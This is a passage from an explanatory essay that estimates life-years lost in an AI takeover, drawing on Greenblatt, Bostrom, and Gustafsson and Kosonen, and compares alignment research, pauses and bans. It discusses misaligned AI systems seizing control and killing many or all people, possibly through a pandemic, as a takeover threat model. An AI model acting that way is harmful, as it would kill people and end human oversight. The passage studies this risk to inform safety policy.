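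Critics dispute this step. In the comments on a forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader points out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of her money on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe may still be a whole galaxy, and an AI system that slightly valued human survival might value the galaxy more. Greenblatt replies that by slight motivation he means a willingness to give up that small share when the choice arises, and he thinks this kind of motivation is fairly natural. Another reader, commenting on the Redwood Research page, accepts the structure of the argument but puts the chance that AI systems would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. On Greenblatt's reasoning, AI systems with full power and no such motivation would leave nobody alive, so that reader's figure implies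 that about 85% or more of people would die.

Nobody has evidence that could settle this, and Greenblatt himself calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The sensible course is to see how the answer varies with the share killed:

| Share of people killed | Life-years lost in a takeover | Saved by cutting the chance of a takeover by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93 billion | 93 million |
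| 50% | 186 billion | 186 million |
| 90% | 335 billion | 335 million |
| 100% | 372 billion | 372 million |

Greenblatt thinks that whether the share is 25% or 90% should make little difference to most people's actions. He notes that humans would lose control of the future either way, and for a longtermist that may be most of what is at stake. A near-termist estimate is much more sensitive to the share. Moving from 90% to 25% cuts the value of preventing a takeover by nearly three-quarters, as much as cutting the chance of a takeover by the same proportion would. Counting years also leaves out what survivors would lose by living under AI systems they could not control.

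The extra factor applies only to a probability of takeover. Someone who starts from the chance that everyone dies has already allowed for it, so applying Greenblatt's 50% again would wrongly halve the answer. The opposite mistake is to treat every existential catastrophe as universal death. The Effective Altruism Forum's calculation based its figure of $375 per life on Toby Ord's 10% estimate, which covers any permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, including some that people could survive. If only half of people died, the price would double to $750.

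The number of years lost also depends on when people die. Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction if everyone is dead within 300 years of it. An extinction 150 years after the takeover would meet this definition, but it would take none of the years that people alive today would ordinarily have left.

Finally, the table assumes that a takeover kills people of all ages in equal proportion. Greenblatt mentions a pandemic as one way AI systems might kill on a large scale. If it mostly killed older people, as Covid-19 did, the deaths of half the population would destroy much less than half the life-years. In the most extreme cases the age bands allow, killing only people under 30 would cause 3.9 billion deaths and destroy 243 billion life-years, while killing only people aged 30 and over would cause 4.4 billion deaths but destroy 129 billion life-years.

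## Counting the years that life extension might add

The total of 372 billion life-years assumes that people will keep dying at 2026 rates. Some philosophers think it therefore leaves out most of what people would lose in an AI catastrophe. Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what the people responsible for it intend, might make it possible to control ageing with medicine. If it would have done so, people killed by misaligned AI lose centuries of life in addition to the decades already counted.

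This argument doesn't rely on future generations, because a woman of 35 who dies in the catastrophe exists now, and the life she loses is hers whether it would have ended in 2075 or in 3400. Merion West's *Why "Longtermism" Needs Anti-Aging Science to Succeed* gives a popular version of the argument, in which the people of the distant future "may include some of us" if anti-ageing science succeeds.

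Counting these years follows naturally from the reason for counting life-years, which is that death is bad because it deprives people of the life they would have had. If a man with an incurable illness has a month to live and someone murders him the day before a cure arrives, the murder deprives him of decades, even though no survival table for his illness would have included them. Anyone who agrees can't dismiss extended years just because they depend on a treatment that doesn't exist yet. They can still doubt that the treatment would have come, or that a thousand extra years would be worth 25 times as much as 40.

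### Bostrom's argument in 2003

Bostrom (2003) set out the main steps near the end of *Astronomical Waste*, an article mostly about people who do not exist yet. He argued that, for a total utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonization by over 10 million years, because so many people could eventually live in space. He then asked what someone should do if their obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist.

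The answer depended on how long existing people could live. If they had no real chance of surviving to enjoy the resources of a spacefaring civilisation, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, or 240 billion life-years. Bostrom put this loss on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important, but it wouldn't automatically take priority over everything else.

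However, he took seriously the chance that a breakthrough in life extension or a "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, might come within current lifetimes. He argued that technology forecasts have such a poor record that nobody could confidently put the probability below about 1%. Even a 1% chance of an astronomically large benefit could be astronomically valuable.

The poor record of forecasts is a good reason to avoid certainty. It gives less support to the 1% figure, because we can't use unreliable forecasts to determine whether the right figure is 1% or 0.1%.

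Bostrom also considered whether vast resources would do anyone much good, noting that Bill Gates doesn't seem to have dramatically higher well-being than many people with far less money. But advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, whose value need not level off in the same way. If it doesn't, a small chance of living for perhaps billions of subjective years (years as a mind experiences them) could outweigh an ordinary 40 years. This also gives existing people a reason to want technology quickly, which can conflict with wanting it to be safe.

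Lewis left the years that life extension might add out of his 2018 estimate. He mentioned that some survivors might "enjoy extremely long and happy lives", but he put no number on the benefit. Even a 1% chance of a 1,400-year life would add nearly 14 years per person, or about 104 billion life-years on top of his 247 billion.

### Where the 1,400 years come from

The figure of 1,400 years comes from Bostrom's 2026 paper, which assumes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's mortality hazard at that of a healthy 20-year-old. In developed countries, about 0.05–0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year. Bostrom takes 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of

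**1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,430 years, or roughly 1,400**

This average covers lives of very different lengths. At a 0.07% annual risk of death, about 3% of people would die within 40 years and half within about 990, while 12% would still be alive after 3,000. Because the risk does not rise with age, a person who had already lived 900 years could expect to live another 1,400, the same as a person of 20.

The result depends heavily on whose death rate we use. In *Prudential Longtermism*, the philosophers Gustafsson and Kosonen use the 2019 death rate for Americans aged 30–31, which was 0.13% and gives a life expectancy of about 770 years. That is little more than half of Bostrom's figure, but 17 times the 44.8 years that people ordinarily have left.

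Bostrom calls his estimate conservative because it assumes only that the risk of death falls to the level of healthy young people. Most deaths at that age have external causes, and superintelligence might also reduce accidents, infectious disease and suicidal depression. Halving the remaining risk would double life expectancy to nearly 2,900 years. He also leaves out mind uploading, which would run a person's mind on a computer. An uploaded person with regular backup copies might survive accidents that would otherwise be fatal.

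The estimate also leaves out rare events such as wars and global catastrophes, because it is based on the deaths of healthy young people in ordinary years. Gustafsson and Kosonen say that their figure of 770 years leaves them out too. Such events matter much more over a thousand years than over 40. An extra 0.1% chance each year of dying in a catastrophe would cut life expectancy from about 1,430 years to about 590. Bostrom expects aligned superintelligence to make the world safer, for example by helping countries avoid war and by countering new bioweapons, but his figure is conservative only if superintelligence succeeds at this as well as at medicine.

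In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom remarks on Bostrom's single-minded focus on people alive today, but he accepts the medical premise. He writes that the prospects for radical life extension "do look excellent" given an aligned superintelligence. Bostrom also considers a more modest case, in which ageing resists treatment and people gain only 20 years. They would then have 60 years left on average, and the added years would make up a third of the loss instead of 97%.

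### A 10% chance of a very long life

Anyone who is unsure whether the treatment would work and reach people has to average over the possibilities. If a person has a 10% chance of 1,400 years and a 90% chance of 40, her expected number of years is

**(10% × 1,400) + (90% × 40) = 140 + 36 = 176 years**

This is 4.4 times the ordinary figure. With 44.8 ordinary years, the result is about 180, or 4.0 times. The 10% has to be her chance of getting the treatment if the AI catastrophe doesn't happen. Lowering it to allow for the catastrophe would count that risk twice, since the formula for expected loss already includes it.

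The unlikely outcome accounts for 140 of the 176 years, or 80%. Few people in this example would live close to 176 more years. Nine in ten would live an average of 40 more years, and the rest an average of 1,400.

| Chance of a 1,400-year life | Expected years | Multiple of 40 years | Share of the total from the long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1 | 0% |
| 1% | 53.6 | 1.3 | 26% |
| 3% | 80.8 | 2.0 | 52% |
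| 10% | 176 | 4.4 | 80% |
| 25% | 380 | 9.5 | 92% |
| 50% | 720 | 18 | 97% |

Each percentage point of probability given to life extension adds 13.6 expected years. Once that probability reaches about 3%, most of the expected years come from the case where lives are extended. Lowering it from 10% to 5% removes 68 years, more than all the years expected without life extension. Better data on populations and death rates could therefore do little to settle the total, and the evidence for any given probability is much weaker than the evidence in a life table.

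If each of 8.3 billion people has 180 years left to live, an action that cuts the chance of universal death by 0.1 percentage points saves about 1.5 billion life-years in expectation. If we count only ordinary remaining years, the same action saves 372 million. If the action costs $3 billion, each life-year costs about $2 under the first estimate and $8 under the second.

### Gustafsson and Kosonen's argument

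Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that this pattern could bring person-affecting views round to longtermism. Their chapter appears in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection that Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) edited. It concerns prudential value, which is how good something is for one particular person. Prudential longtermism holds for a person if our acts affect her expected well-being mainly through what happens to her in the far future, which they take to begin 100 years from now. The argument runs as follows:

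1. On a person-affecting view, the only people we can make better or worse off are those who already exist, and perhaps those who will exist very soon, because our acts change who exists after that.
2. There is some chance that anti-ageing treatment or mind uploading will keep some of these people alive into the far future.
3. If this happened, they could have far more well-being after the next 100 years than during them.
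4. To work out what is at stake for a person, we should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. A small chance of an enormous benefit can then outweigh everything that is likely to happen to her.
5. Most of the expected well-being of some people alive today may therefore lie in the far future, and a moral view that counts only existing people may have to give the far future most of its attention.

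If this is right, it also affects views that people rarely associate with the far future. For instance, someone who puts family and friends first would have reason to care mainly about what happens to those people centuries from now.

Gustafsson and Kosonen first test the argument on anti-ageing treatment. With a hazard of 0.13%, a person who had stopped ageing could expect 93.7 years of life within the next century and about 676 after it. Without treatment, she has 50 years left, roughly the figure for an American of 30. If *q* is the chance that the treatment works for her, most of her expected years lie beyond the next century when

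**676*q* > 93.7*q* + 50(1 − *q*)**

This is true whenever *q* is above about 8%. With Bostrom's figures of 1,400 and 40 years, the threshold falls to about 3%.

The test counts years, and most of a person's expected years can be in the far future, even if she can't do much about them now. She can put off most of what she could do for her 500th year until her 400th, but she can't put off avoiding death, because dying now would take away all her later years. The argument therefore applies more clearly to an AI catastrophe than to most other choices.

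Gustafsson and Kosonen say that prudential longtermism makes avoiding any early death more pressing. A forum post, *an analogy between longtermism and lifespan extension*, applies similar reasoning to a personal budget. It compares spending $12,000 a year on a health regimen that would lengthen life by 20% with spending the same money on things that could improve the quality of life by 30%. The regimen looks like the worse buy unless the extra years keep the author alive until medicine can stop ageing, in which case they would lead to a great many more.

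### From anti-ageing to uploaded minds

Gustafsson and Kosonen also defend a stronger conclusion, that the far future matters overwhelmingly more to some living people than the next 100 years do. Their test is whether a person can expect at least 10,000 times as many years after the next century as during it. Anti-ageing treatment would give a ratio of only about seven, even if it were certain to work. To meet the test, the person's annual risk of death would have to fall to one in a million or less. Cryonics, which stores a dead person's brain or body at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, has the same problem, because an accident could still destroy the revived brain.

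Gustafsson and Kosonen therefore turn to mind uploading, which would start from a scan of the person's brain. Whether she gains anything depends on whether the simulation is conscious and whether its future matters to her in the way her own future does. They think mental continuity is probably what matters in survival. This could be continuity through overlapping chains of memory and other psychological links, or through a continuing stream of consciousness, and a computer might preserve either.

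A single simulation isn't enough, however long it runs, because it may gradually forget its past. Suppose it keeps a fraction *w* of its psychology from each year to the next, and that the original person's stake in each later year shrinks by the same fraction. An endless life is then worth only as much to her as this number of years at full weight:

***w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w* ÷ (1 − *w*)**

If *w* is 99%, an endless life counts as 99 years. To meet the 10,000-to-one test, the simulation would have to keep 99.9999% of its psychology every year. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that such fading could also undermine the weaker conclusion about anti-ageing, since a biological person who lives for centuries forgets too.

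Copying could make up the difference. Once a scan of a person exists, a computer could run many simulations of her. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that more copies are better for her. They begin with one copy that lives happily for four years. Adding a second copy that lives happily for one year seems no worse for her. Giving both copies three years instead seems better still, because one loses a year while the other gains two. It follows that two three-year lives are better for her than a single four-year life.

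On this view, the value of the copies adds up, so a million of them could be worth about a million times as much to her as one. Each copy would also have a reason to make more. Enough copies could outweigh the fading of her connection to each one.

People can reject this argument if they doubt that a simulation would be conscious, or that its happiness would benefit the person whose brain was scanned. They may also think that two copies are no better for her than one. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept that few people can be certain of the assumptions they make, and they don't claim that any of the technologies is likely to work. They think a small chance is enough because the possible benefit is so large.

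This makes the conclusion very sensitive to remote possibilities. A one-in-a-million chance of living a billion years adds 1,000 years to a person's expected lifespan, while a 50% chance of Bostrom's 1,400-year life adds only 680. Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge the worry that such reasoning is fanatical. They reply that people who depart from expected utility theory are vulnerable to "money pumps", series of trades that they would accept one by one but that are certain to leave them worse off.

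In a near-termist estimate of AI risk, a 10% chance that medicine controls ageing is enough to multiply the years people would ordinarily have left by four, even without uploaded minds or copies. But someone who includes that chance needs a reason to leave out a far smaller chance of a billion years of life, and multiplying values by probabilities doesn't provide one.

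## The objection that extended years bring speculative value back in

Many people limit an estimate to the living because they distrust the longtermist argument, which depends on enormous, remote and poorly evidenced benefits. The benefits of a 1,400-year life are also enormous, remote and poorly evidenced. According to this objection, an estimate that includes extended years leaves out the unborn but brings back the kind of value that made people wary of counting them.

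Gustafsson and Kosonen give the critics some support, since they present very long lives as a new path to longtermism. On one moral view they consider, we should minimise the strongest complaint anyone could have, and the people who stood to lose the longest lives would have the strongest complaints. Someone who rejected longtermism because of what it requires of the present generation may then face many of the same requirements again.

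The arithmetic is open to the same suspicion. A person with a 10% chance of a 1,400-year life has about 180 expected years to lose, but with a 1% chance she has about 58. The total changes threefold between a 10% chance and a 1% chance, and nobody can tell which is right. A critic can make this objection while accepting that medicine might one day control ageing.

Counting extended years may also drive away the people the estimate was meant to persuade. Shulman and Thornley wanted an argument that democratic governments could use. Haggstrom imagines asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he expects most of them to find the question absurd. A commenter on Bostrom's paper at LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, says that many people see the pursuit of immortality as hubris and suggests that some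 of them may dislike the prospect almost as much as the end of humanity.

### Three meanings of "near-termist"

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what people mean by "near-termist". They may mean that only people alive today count, that only effects in the next few decades count, or that only well-evidenced effects count. Ordinary remaining years mostly meet all three conditions, so people rarely have to choose between these meanings unless they also count extended years.

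| What might count | Only living people | Only the next 50 years | Only well-evidenced effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary remaining years of a 40-year-old | Yes | Almost all | Yes |
| The life of a child born in 2040 | No | In part | Yes |
| Extended years of people alive today | Yes | Almost none | Disputed |
| Lives in future space settlements | No | No | No |

If the rule is that only people alive today count, the objection fails, because a rule about whose life counts can't exclude any of a living person's years based on when she would live them.

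This rule may require counting more than extended years. Other commenters on Bostrom's paper point out that living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and he agrees. If satisfying these preferences benefits the people who hold them, humanity's survival after their deaths would count for something, even in an estimate that gives the unborn no weight of their own. Critics who want to exclude the far future therefore need a rule based on something other than whose lives count.

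A time limit does exclude most extended years. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, suggest that the far future begins about 100 years from now, as Gustafsson and Kosonen do. A person whose annual risk of death stayed at 0.07% could expect about 97 years of life within the next century and more than 1,300 after it. If we count only the next century, a 10% chance of the treatment gives

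**(10% × 97) + (90% × 44.8) ≈ 50 years**

This is only 12% more than the ordinary figure, whereas counting every year gives four times the ordinary figure. If the objection is meant this way, it is right, and almost all of the effect of life extension disappears.

The limit is hard to justify. Taken literally, it gives full weight to a person's life 99 years from now and none to the same person's life two years later. A shorter limit would also remove ordinary years, since children under 15 have almost 69 years left on average. Health services don't apply such a limit when they vaccinate a newborn against a virus that could cause cancer fifty years later. People who favour a limit usually have a further reason for it. They may think later benefits matter less, which is an argument for discounting, or that nobody can predict events so far ahead, which is a point about evidence.

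### Whether the evidence is good enough

The objection is strongest under the third meaning. Demographers can check a life table against records of deaths, but no treatment has ever held people's mortality at the level of a 20-year-old, so any probability assigned to such a treatment is a judgement.

Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with a similar complaint about their own figures for the far future, but they answer that a probability can be unreasonable even if nobody has a conclusive argument against it. Suppose someone expects only 100 trillion future people, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, and thinks $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. AI safety spending would then save 0.001 lives per $100, compared with about 0.025 for malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill find this combination of estimates unreasonable, though they accept that the point is contentious.

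The same answer is weaker for life extension. Their critic has to be very pessimistic about three numbers, whereas a sceptic about extended years needs to be pessimistic about only one, the chance of a 1,400-year life. Lowering that chance from 5% to 0.5% cuts the extra years from 68 to about 7, and neither probability is plainly unreasonable.

A better reply is that a strict evidence rule would exclude much more than extended years. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and no experiment has measured how much safety spending would reduce the risk. Someone who accepts rough judgements about both can't reject extended years merely because they depend on another. Bostrom makes a related point when he calls life extension a "mundane" consideration, meaning that most educated people today would understand it and not find it outlandish, "given the postulated technological advances". If AI becomes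 powerful enough to kill everyone, it may also be powerful enough to transform medicine.

This reply shows that critics should apply their standard consistently, but it doesn't make the treatment likely. An AI system might be able to start a deadly pandemic long before any system could control ageing. The "mundane" test also judges ideas by how strange they seem, and a familiar idea can have very little evidence behind it.

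An estimate that counts speculative benefits must also count speculative harms, or it will be too high. Commenters on Bostrom's paper argue that fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, are no more exotic than a cure for ageing, and that the same medicine could prolong them. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose there is a 10% chance of 1,400 good years and a 3% chance of 1,400 years that are as bad as the others are good. Including the bad outcome lowers the expected value per person from about 180 good years to about 137.

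Another way to respond to weak evidence is to use a range of probabilities. On the approach that Greaves and MacAskill describe, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. If the chance of the treatment ranges from 0 to 20%, a person can expect to lose between 45 and 316 years. A safety measure would then be clearly better than a well-tested programme of pain relief only if it were better at 0%, where a person has only the 45 ordinary years to lose.

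Dislike of unknown odds may also be a reason to give extended years less weight. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Greaves and MacAskill consider this preference irrational, and add that an altruist who had it should worry about uncertainty in how the world turns out, not in her own contribution. A person who disagrees with them on both points has a reason to discount extended years even if she thinks the treatment has a reasonable chance of working.

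### How small a probability is too small

Critics of expected-value reasoning also raise an objection that would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand will die. They accept that saving the thousand seems at least permissible, and they consider this objection one of the most plausible ways the case for longtermism could fail.

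A 10% chance of controlling ageing is far higher than a one-in-a-trillion chance, and patients often accept unpleasant treatments with a 10% chance of success. The possible gain is also far smaller than the ones longtermists consider. A 1,400-year life is 31 times the ordinary one, whereas even 100 trillion future people would be about 12,000 times today's population. A 0.1% chance of a 1,400-year life adds only about 1.4 years to a person's expected total, so very small probabilities of a gain this size can't decide the result.

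The worry becomes serious when the lives get much longer. Almost nobody would swap the rest of an ordinary life for a one-in-a-million chance of living ten million times as long, with immediate death otherwise. Yet the swap would multiply their expected years by ten. An estimate that includes uploaded minds living for a billion years uses the same kind of calculation. Critics can therefore accept counting a 10% chance of 1,400 years this way and still object to using the method for far longer lives.

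One solution is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. Greaves and MacAskill describe an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that makes any such rule look arbitrary. It uses a series of gambles that starts with a guaranteed benefit, and each later gamble has a slightly lower chance of success but a much larger prize. Someone who accepts every step ends up with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. To avoid this, they must stop somewhere and hold that, at that point, no prize could be large enough to make up for a minute drop in probability. A government could still adopt a threshold as a working rule, but it would have to choose the number by convention.

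The threshold must also be low enough not to exclude the safety measure itself. An action that cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points prevents one in 1 case out of 1,000. With a 10% chance of the treatment, the action saves extended years in 1 case out of 10,000. Societies routinely act on smaller chances. Greaves and MacAskill note that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody considers wearing a helmet fanatical.

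The odds are much longer for one donor. If the action costs $3 billion, a $10,000 gift has about a 1 in 300 million chance of preventing the catastrophe, assuming its effect is proportional to its size. The chance that it saves extended years is about 1 in 3 billion. For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that wearing a seat belt on a one-mile drive cuts the risk of death by about one in a billion. A donor who refuses to act on such small chances already has a reason not to fund existential risk reduction before she considers life extension, which makes the odds only ten times longer.

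Gustafsson and Kosonen discuss a stranger argument that would limit the effect of tiny probabilities. It is related to the Doomsday Argument, according to which we can infer from our early place in history that humanity won't last very long. In the personal version, you treat the present moment as a random sample from all the moments of your life. If you were going to live for 1,400 more years, it would be surprising to find yourself only 35 years old.

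The effect is large. Suppose a 35-year-old will die at either 80 or 1,435. A random moment in the longer life is about 18 times less likely to fall in any particular early year than a random moment in the shorter one. A 10% chance of the longer life therefore shrinks to about 0.6%, and the extra expected years fall from about 136 to about 8. For much longer lives, the adjustment almost exactly cancels the gain in length. A one-in-a-million chance of living a billion years would add less than an hour of expected life, instead of 1,000 years.

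Bostrom has objected that the sample should include other people's moments as well as your own, which removes the adjustment. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that this works only if we already know how long people live on average, which is in doubt when the subject is life extension. The argument is too contested to decide a budget, but it does show that a probability need not stay fixed as the payoff grows, whereas the calculation for a billion-year life assumes that it does.

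### What it means to leave the years out

Defenders of extended years can say that leaving them out values them at zero, which is a more extreme assumption than it looks. Extended years add less than a tenth to a person's 44.8 ordinary years only if the chance of a 1,400-year life is below about 1 in 300. Some people may believe the chance is that low, and others may think the extra years would be worth very little to the person who lived them. Anyone who believes neither and still leaves the years out will underestimate the loss.

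The reply applies only to people who present the ordinary total as a complete estimate. Analysts can instead describe their totals as minimums, as Jones does when he leaves out future generations. They then make no claim about what the missing years are worth.

A report can also put the extended years on a separate line. For an action that cuts the chance of universal death by 0.1 percentage points, it could give:

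- 372 million ordinary life-years
- about 112 million extended life-years for each percentage point of probability that everyone would otherwise live for 1,400 years

A reader who puts that probability at 10% can add about 1.1 billion life-years, and one who thinks the idea absurd can add nothing. Neither has to separate the life-table estimate from a combined total.

Bostrom defends his paper's narrow focus similarly. He sees the person-affecting stance as one part of a more complicated ethics, or as one group in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to study the parts one at a time. He told his critics on LessWrong that he would not endorse the stance as a complete view.

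Reporting ordinary and extended years on separate lines makes the disagreement visible, but an official still has to decide how much weight to give the extended years before spending any money. One workable rule would be to approve a measure only if ordinary years justify it, and to use extended years to choose between the measures that pass. This would suit an agency that has to answer to sceptical voters. It would also reject some measures that the extended years alone would justify, which a person who takes those years seriously would regard as a real loss.

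### Waiting to see whether the treatment arrives

Another reply to Gustafsson and Kosonen is that a person can wait to plan for a very long life until she knows whether medicine can control ageing, which she will find out within an ordinary lifetime. Until then, she loses little by not planning centuries ahead, and she could waste part of the only life she is sure of by acting as though she had a thousand years. On this view, even a good chance of a very long life gives her almost no reason to change what she does today.

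This is good advice about savings, careers and most other plans. But she can't put off avoiding death, or avoiding injuries that would destroy her memory or personality. If an AI catastrophe comes in 2036 and the treatment would have come in 2050, the people it kills will die before they can learn how long they could have lived.

Waiting may still make sense for a government that is deciding how much to spend, if the news about the treatment is likely to come before the danger. Suppose a safety measure is so expensive that it is worth buying only if people have more than 100 years each to lose. Ordinary years alone wouldn't justify it. With a 10% chance of a 1,400-year life, the expected loss is 180 years, so buying now gives a surplus of about 80. A government that waited for the news would buy only if the treatment worked, and its expected surplus would be

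**10% × (1,400 − 100) = 130 years**

Waiting is better if the catastrophe is certain not to happen before then and the measure will work just as well later. If the catastrophe happens first, waiting achieves nothing. If the chance of that is *d*, the surplus from waiting is 130 × (1 − *d*), and buying now is better once *d* is above about 38%.

In the case of AI, *d* may be very high. Bostrom expects superintelligence to develop the treatment, so the danger would arrive with the system that could provide it, or earlier. Nobody could confirm that superintelligence can control ageing without first building it. Earlier evidence could come only from weaker AI systems or ordinary medical research. If neither makes much progress on ageing first, a government that waits for proof will have to face the risk without that proof.

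The wait-and-see reply is right that a person with 45 years left already has a strong reason to avoid dying in an AI catastrophe. The extended years change only how much it is worth spending to avoid that death.

### Whether the case needs the extra years

For a government that uses the value of a statistical life, the case for spending on AI safety usually doesn't depend on counting extended years. Cutting the chance of universal death by 0.1 percentage points would avert an expected 330,000 deaths among 330 million Americans. At $10 million each, that is worth $3.3 trillion. The Effective Altruism Forum calculation put the cost of such a cut at $3 billion, so the spending could be a thousand times less effective than assumed and still pay for itself in the United States alone. Jones's baseline recommendation of 15.8% of GDP also excludes extended years.

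This also answers much of the worry about the audience. Haggstrom's question was about accepting a risk of catastrophe in return for a very long life. A voter who finds that bargain absurd can still support spending to reduce the risk, because a catastrophe would also take the ordinary years she has left. The argument for that spending doesn't depend on 1,400-year lives, and an advocate who leads with them gives her a reason to dismiss it.

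Extended years matter more when the risk is small or safety spending achieves little. In Jones's model, for instance, a risk of 0.1% justifies no spending if his other baseline assumptions hold. On the simplified version of his formula, a life would have to be worth about 3.3 times as much before any spending made sense. If the value of a life rose in line with expected years, with no discounting, a 10% chance of a 1,400-year life would raise it four times. The formula would then recommend spending about 4% of GDP:

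**(0.5 × 0.1% × 120 × 4) − 0.2 = 0.04**

With a 5% chance of controlling ageing, the value of a life would rise only 2.5 times and the best amount to spend would still be zero. The recommendation changes at a probability of about 8%. The objection is strongest here, because whether to spend nothing or about a trillion dollars a year would depend on whether the chance is 5% or 10%.

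## Which future the dead are compared with

A person who dies loses years only in comparison with a baseline, a future in which she would have lived longer. The baseline for ordinary years has been a future with today's death rates, and the baseline for extended years has been one in which superintelligence has brought ageing under control. Other baselines are possible, and the right one depends partly on how the catastrophe is prevented.

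### Two people aged 30

GeoRank's life tables are period tables, which hold one year's death rates fixed for the rest of a person's life. In them, the average 30-year-old can expect to live 35 more years in the country with the lowest life expectancy and 57 in the country with the highest. These two can serve as examples of a poor country and a rich one.

A cohort table follows people born in the same year and uses the death rates they face at each age. A woman who is 30 today will turn 70 in 2066, so her risk of dying at 70 depends on the medicine of 2066. If death rates keep falling, she will live longer than the period table implies. For people still alive, most of a cohort table has to be forecast.

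A simple model gives a rough estimate of the difference. An adult's risk of death rises by very roughly 10% with each year of age. If death rates at every age also fall by 1% each calendar year, a person's own risk rises by only about 9% a year. Under these assumptions, the 30-year-old in the rich country has about 62 years left and the one in the poor country about 38.

The third candidate is a single life table for everyone. The Global Burden of Disease study, which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) coordinates, measures how many years of life people around the world lose to each disease. It takes the years left at each age from IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Reference Life Table*, which combines the lowest death rates seen at each age in any place with more than 5 million people. Wherever a 30-year-old lives, the table should give her slightly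 more remaining years than she would have in even the longest-lived country, so probably about 59.

| Baseline | Years left at 30, poor country | Years left at 30, rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Period table | 35 | 57 |
| Cohort table, death rates falling 1% a year | 38 | 62 |
| Cohort table, death rates falling 2% a year | 41 | 69 |
| Global Burden of Disease reference table | about 59 | about 59 |

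The reference table suits its purpose because it counts a death at 30 the same in Chad as in Japan, but it doesn't predict how long anyone will live. The 30-year-old in the poor country has 24 more years on the reference table than on the period table, and she would probably lose most of them to poverty and disease even without an AI catastrophe. An estimate that used the reference table would attribute the loss of those years to AI too. But a comparison of AI safety with malaria prevention should use the same table for both, or the same person's death will count for 59 years in one total and 35 in the other.

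A cohort table is, in principle, the right choice for estimating the years people would actually have lived. Applying the 1% model to each age band raises the world total from 372 billion life-years to roughly 405 billion. Most of the increase goes to the young because, as Bostrom points out, a child is very likely to reach 40 and will then have had four more decades of medical progress than someone who is 40 now. The period table is a cautious approximation, and its error of about 9% is small compared with the other uncertainties.

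### A baseline with other catastrophes in it

People who escape an AI catastrophe may still die in a war or a pandemic. IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2019 (GBD 2019) Life Tables 1950-2019* come in two versions, one with deaths from wars and natural disasters and one without. Even the version that includes these deaths covers only disasters that have already happened, so it doesn't show how likely a worse one is.

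Bostrom expects the danger from other technologies to grow if nobody builds superintelligence. He also thinks AI systems just short of it could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make bioweapons or by raising the stakes between rival countries until they go to war. In one version of his model, the yearly risk of death doubles from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20, which cuts the average time left from 40 years to 20.

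A smaller risk of another catastrophe, such as 0.1% a year, would shorten the expected life of a person with 44.8 years left by only about one year, but it would more than halve a 1,400-year life. Leaving out other catastrophes is therefore a serious fault in an estimate of extended years, though a minor one if the estimate covers only ordinary years.

The baseline should also include any AI risk that remains. Suppose a safety measure stops one dangerous system, but there is a 20% chance that another kills everyone ten years later. Someone with 40 years left would gain 34 years from the measure:

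**40 − (20% × 30) = 34**

A method that made all later systems safe as well would give her the full 40.

### How the action prevents the catastrophe

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation she has perhaps several months to live, and if it succeeds she has many years. Suppose that, as things stand, she would die on the operating table. If a better surgeon operated instead, she would get the many years. Cancelling the operation would also prevent her death on the table, but she would have only the months. Postponing it until a better surgeon was available would give her the years only if she survived the wait.

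AI policies differ in the same way. If alignment research prevents the catastrophe, superintelligence still arrives and may bring ageing under control. If a permanent ban prevents the catastrophe, people get extra years only if medicine controls ageing without superintelligence. With a temporary pause, people have to live until the pause ends to have a chance of benefiting from superintelligence.

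To put numbers on this, suppose each action cuts the chance of universal death by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that:

- With aligned superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of a treatment that gives everyone then alive 1,400 years.
- Without superintelligence, the chance is 1%. This 1% is part of the 10%, because ordinary medicine might succeed in either case.
- Aligned superintelligence would arrive now if nobody delayed it.

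These probabilities are only illustrative. A person can expect about 180 years with alignment research, as in the earlier example, and about 58 with a permanent ban.

For a ten-year pause, we need to know how many people would survive it. At today's death rates, about 92% of people now alive would, with an average of 38 ordinary years left. The treatment would therefore add 1,362 years to each survivor's life. The 1% chance from ordinary medicine is unaffected by the pause, and only the other 9% has to wait:

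**44.8 + (1% × 1,355) + (9% × 92% × 1,362) ≈ 171 years**

Only about two in five people now alive would survive a 50-year pause, so much more of the benefit disappears.

| How the action prevents the catastrophe | Expected years per person | Life-years saved by a 0.1-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, with no delay | 180 | 1.5 billion |
| Ten-year pause | 171 | 1.4 billion |
| 50-year pause | 112 | 930 million |
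| Permanent ban | 58 | 480 million |

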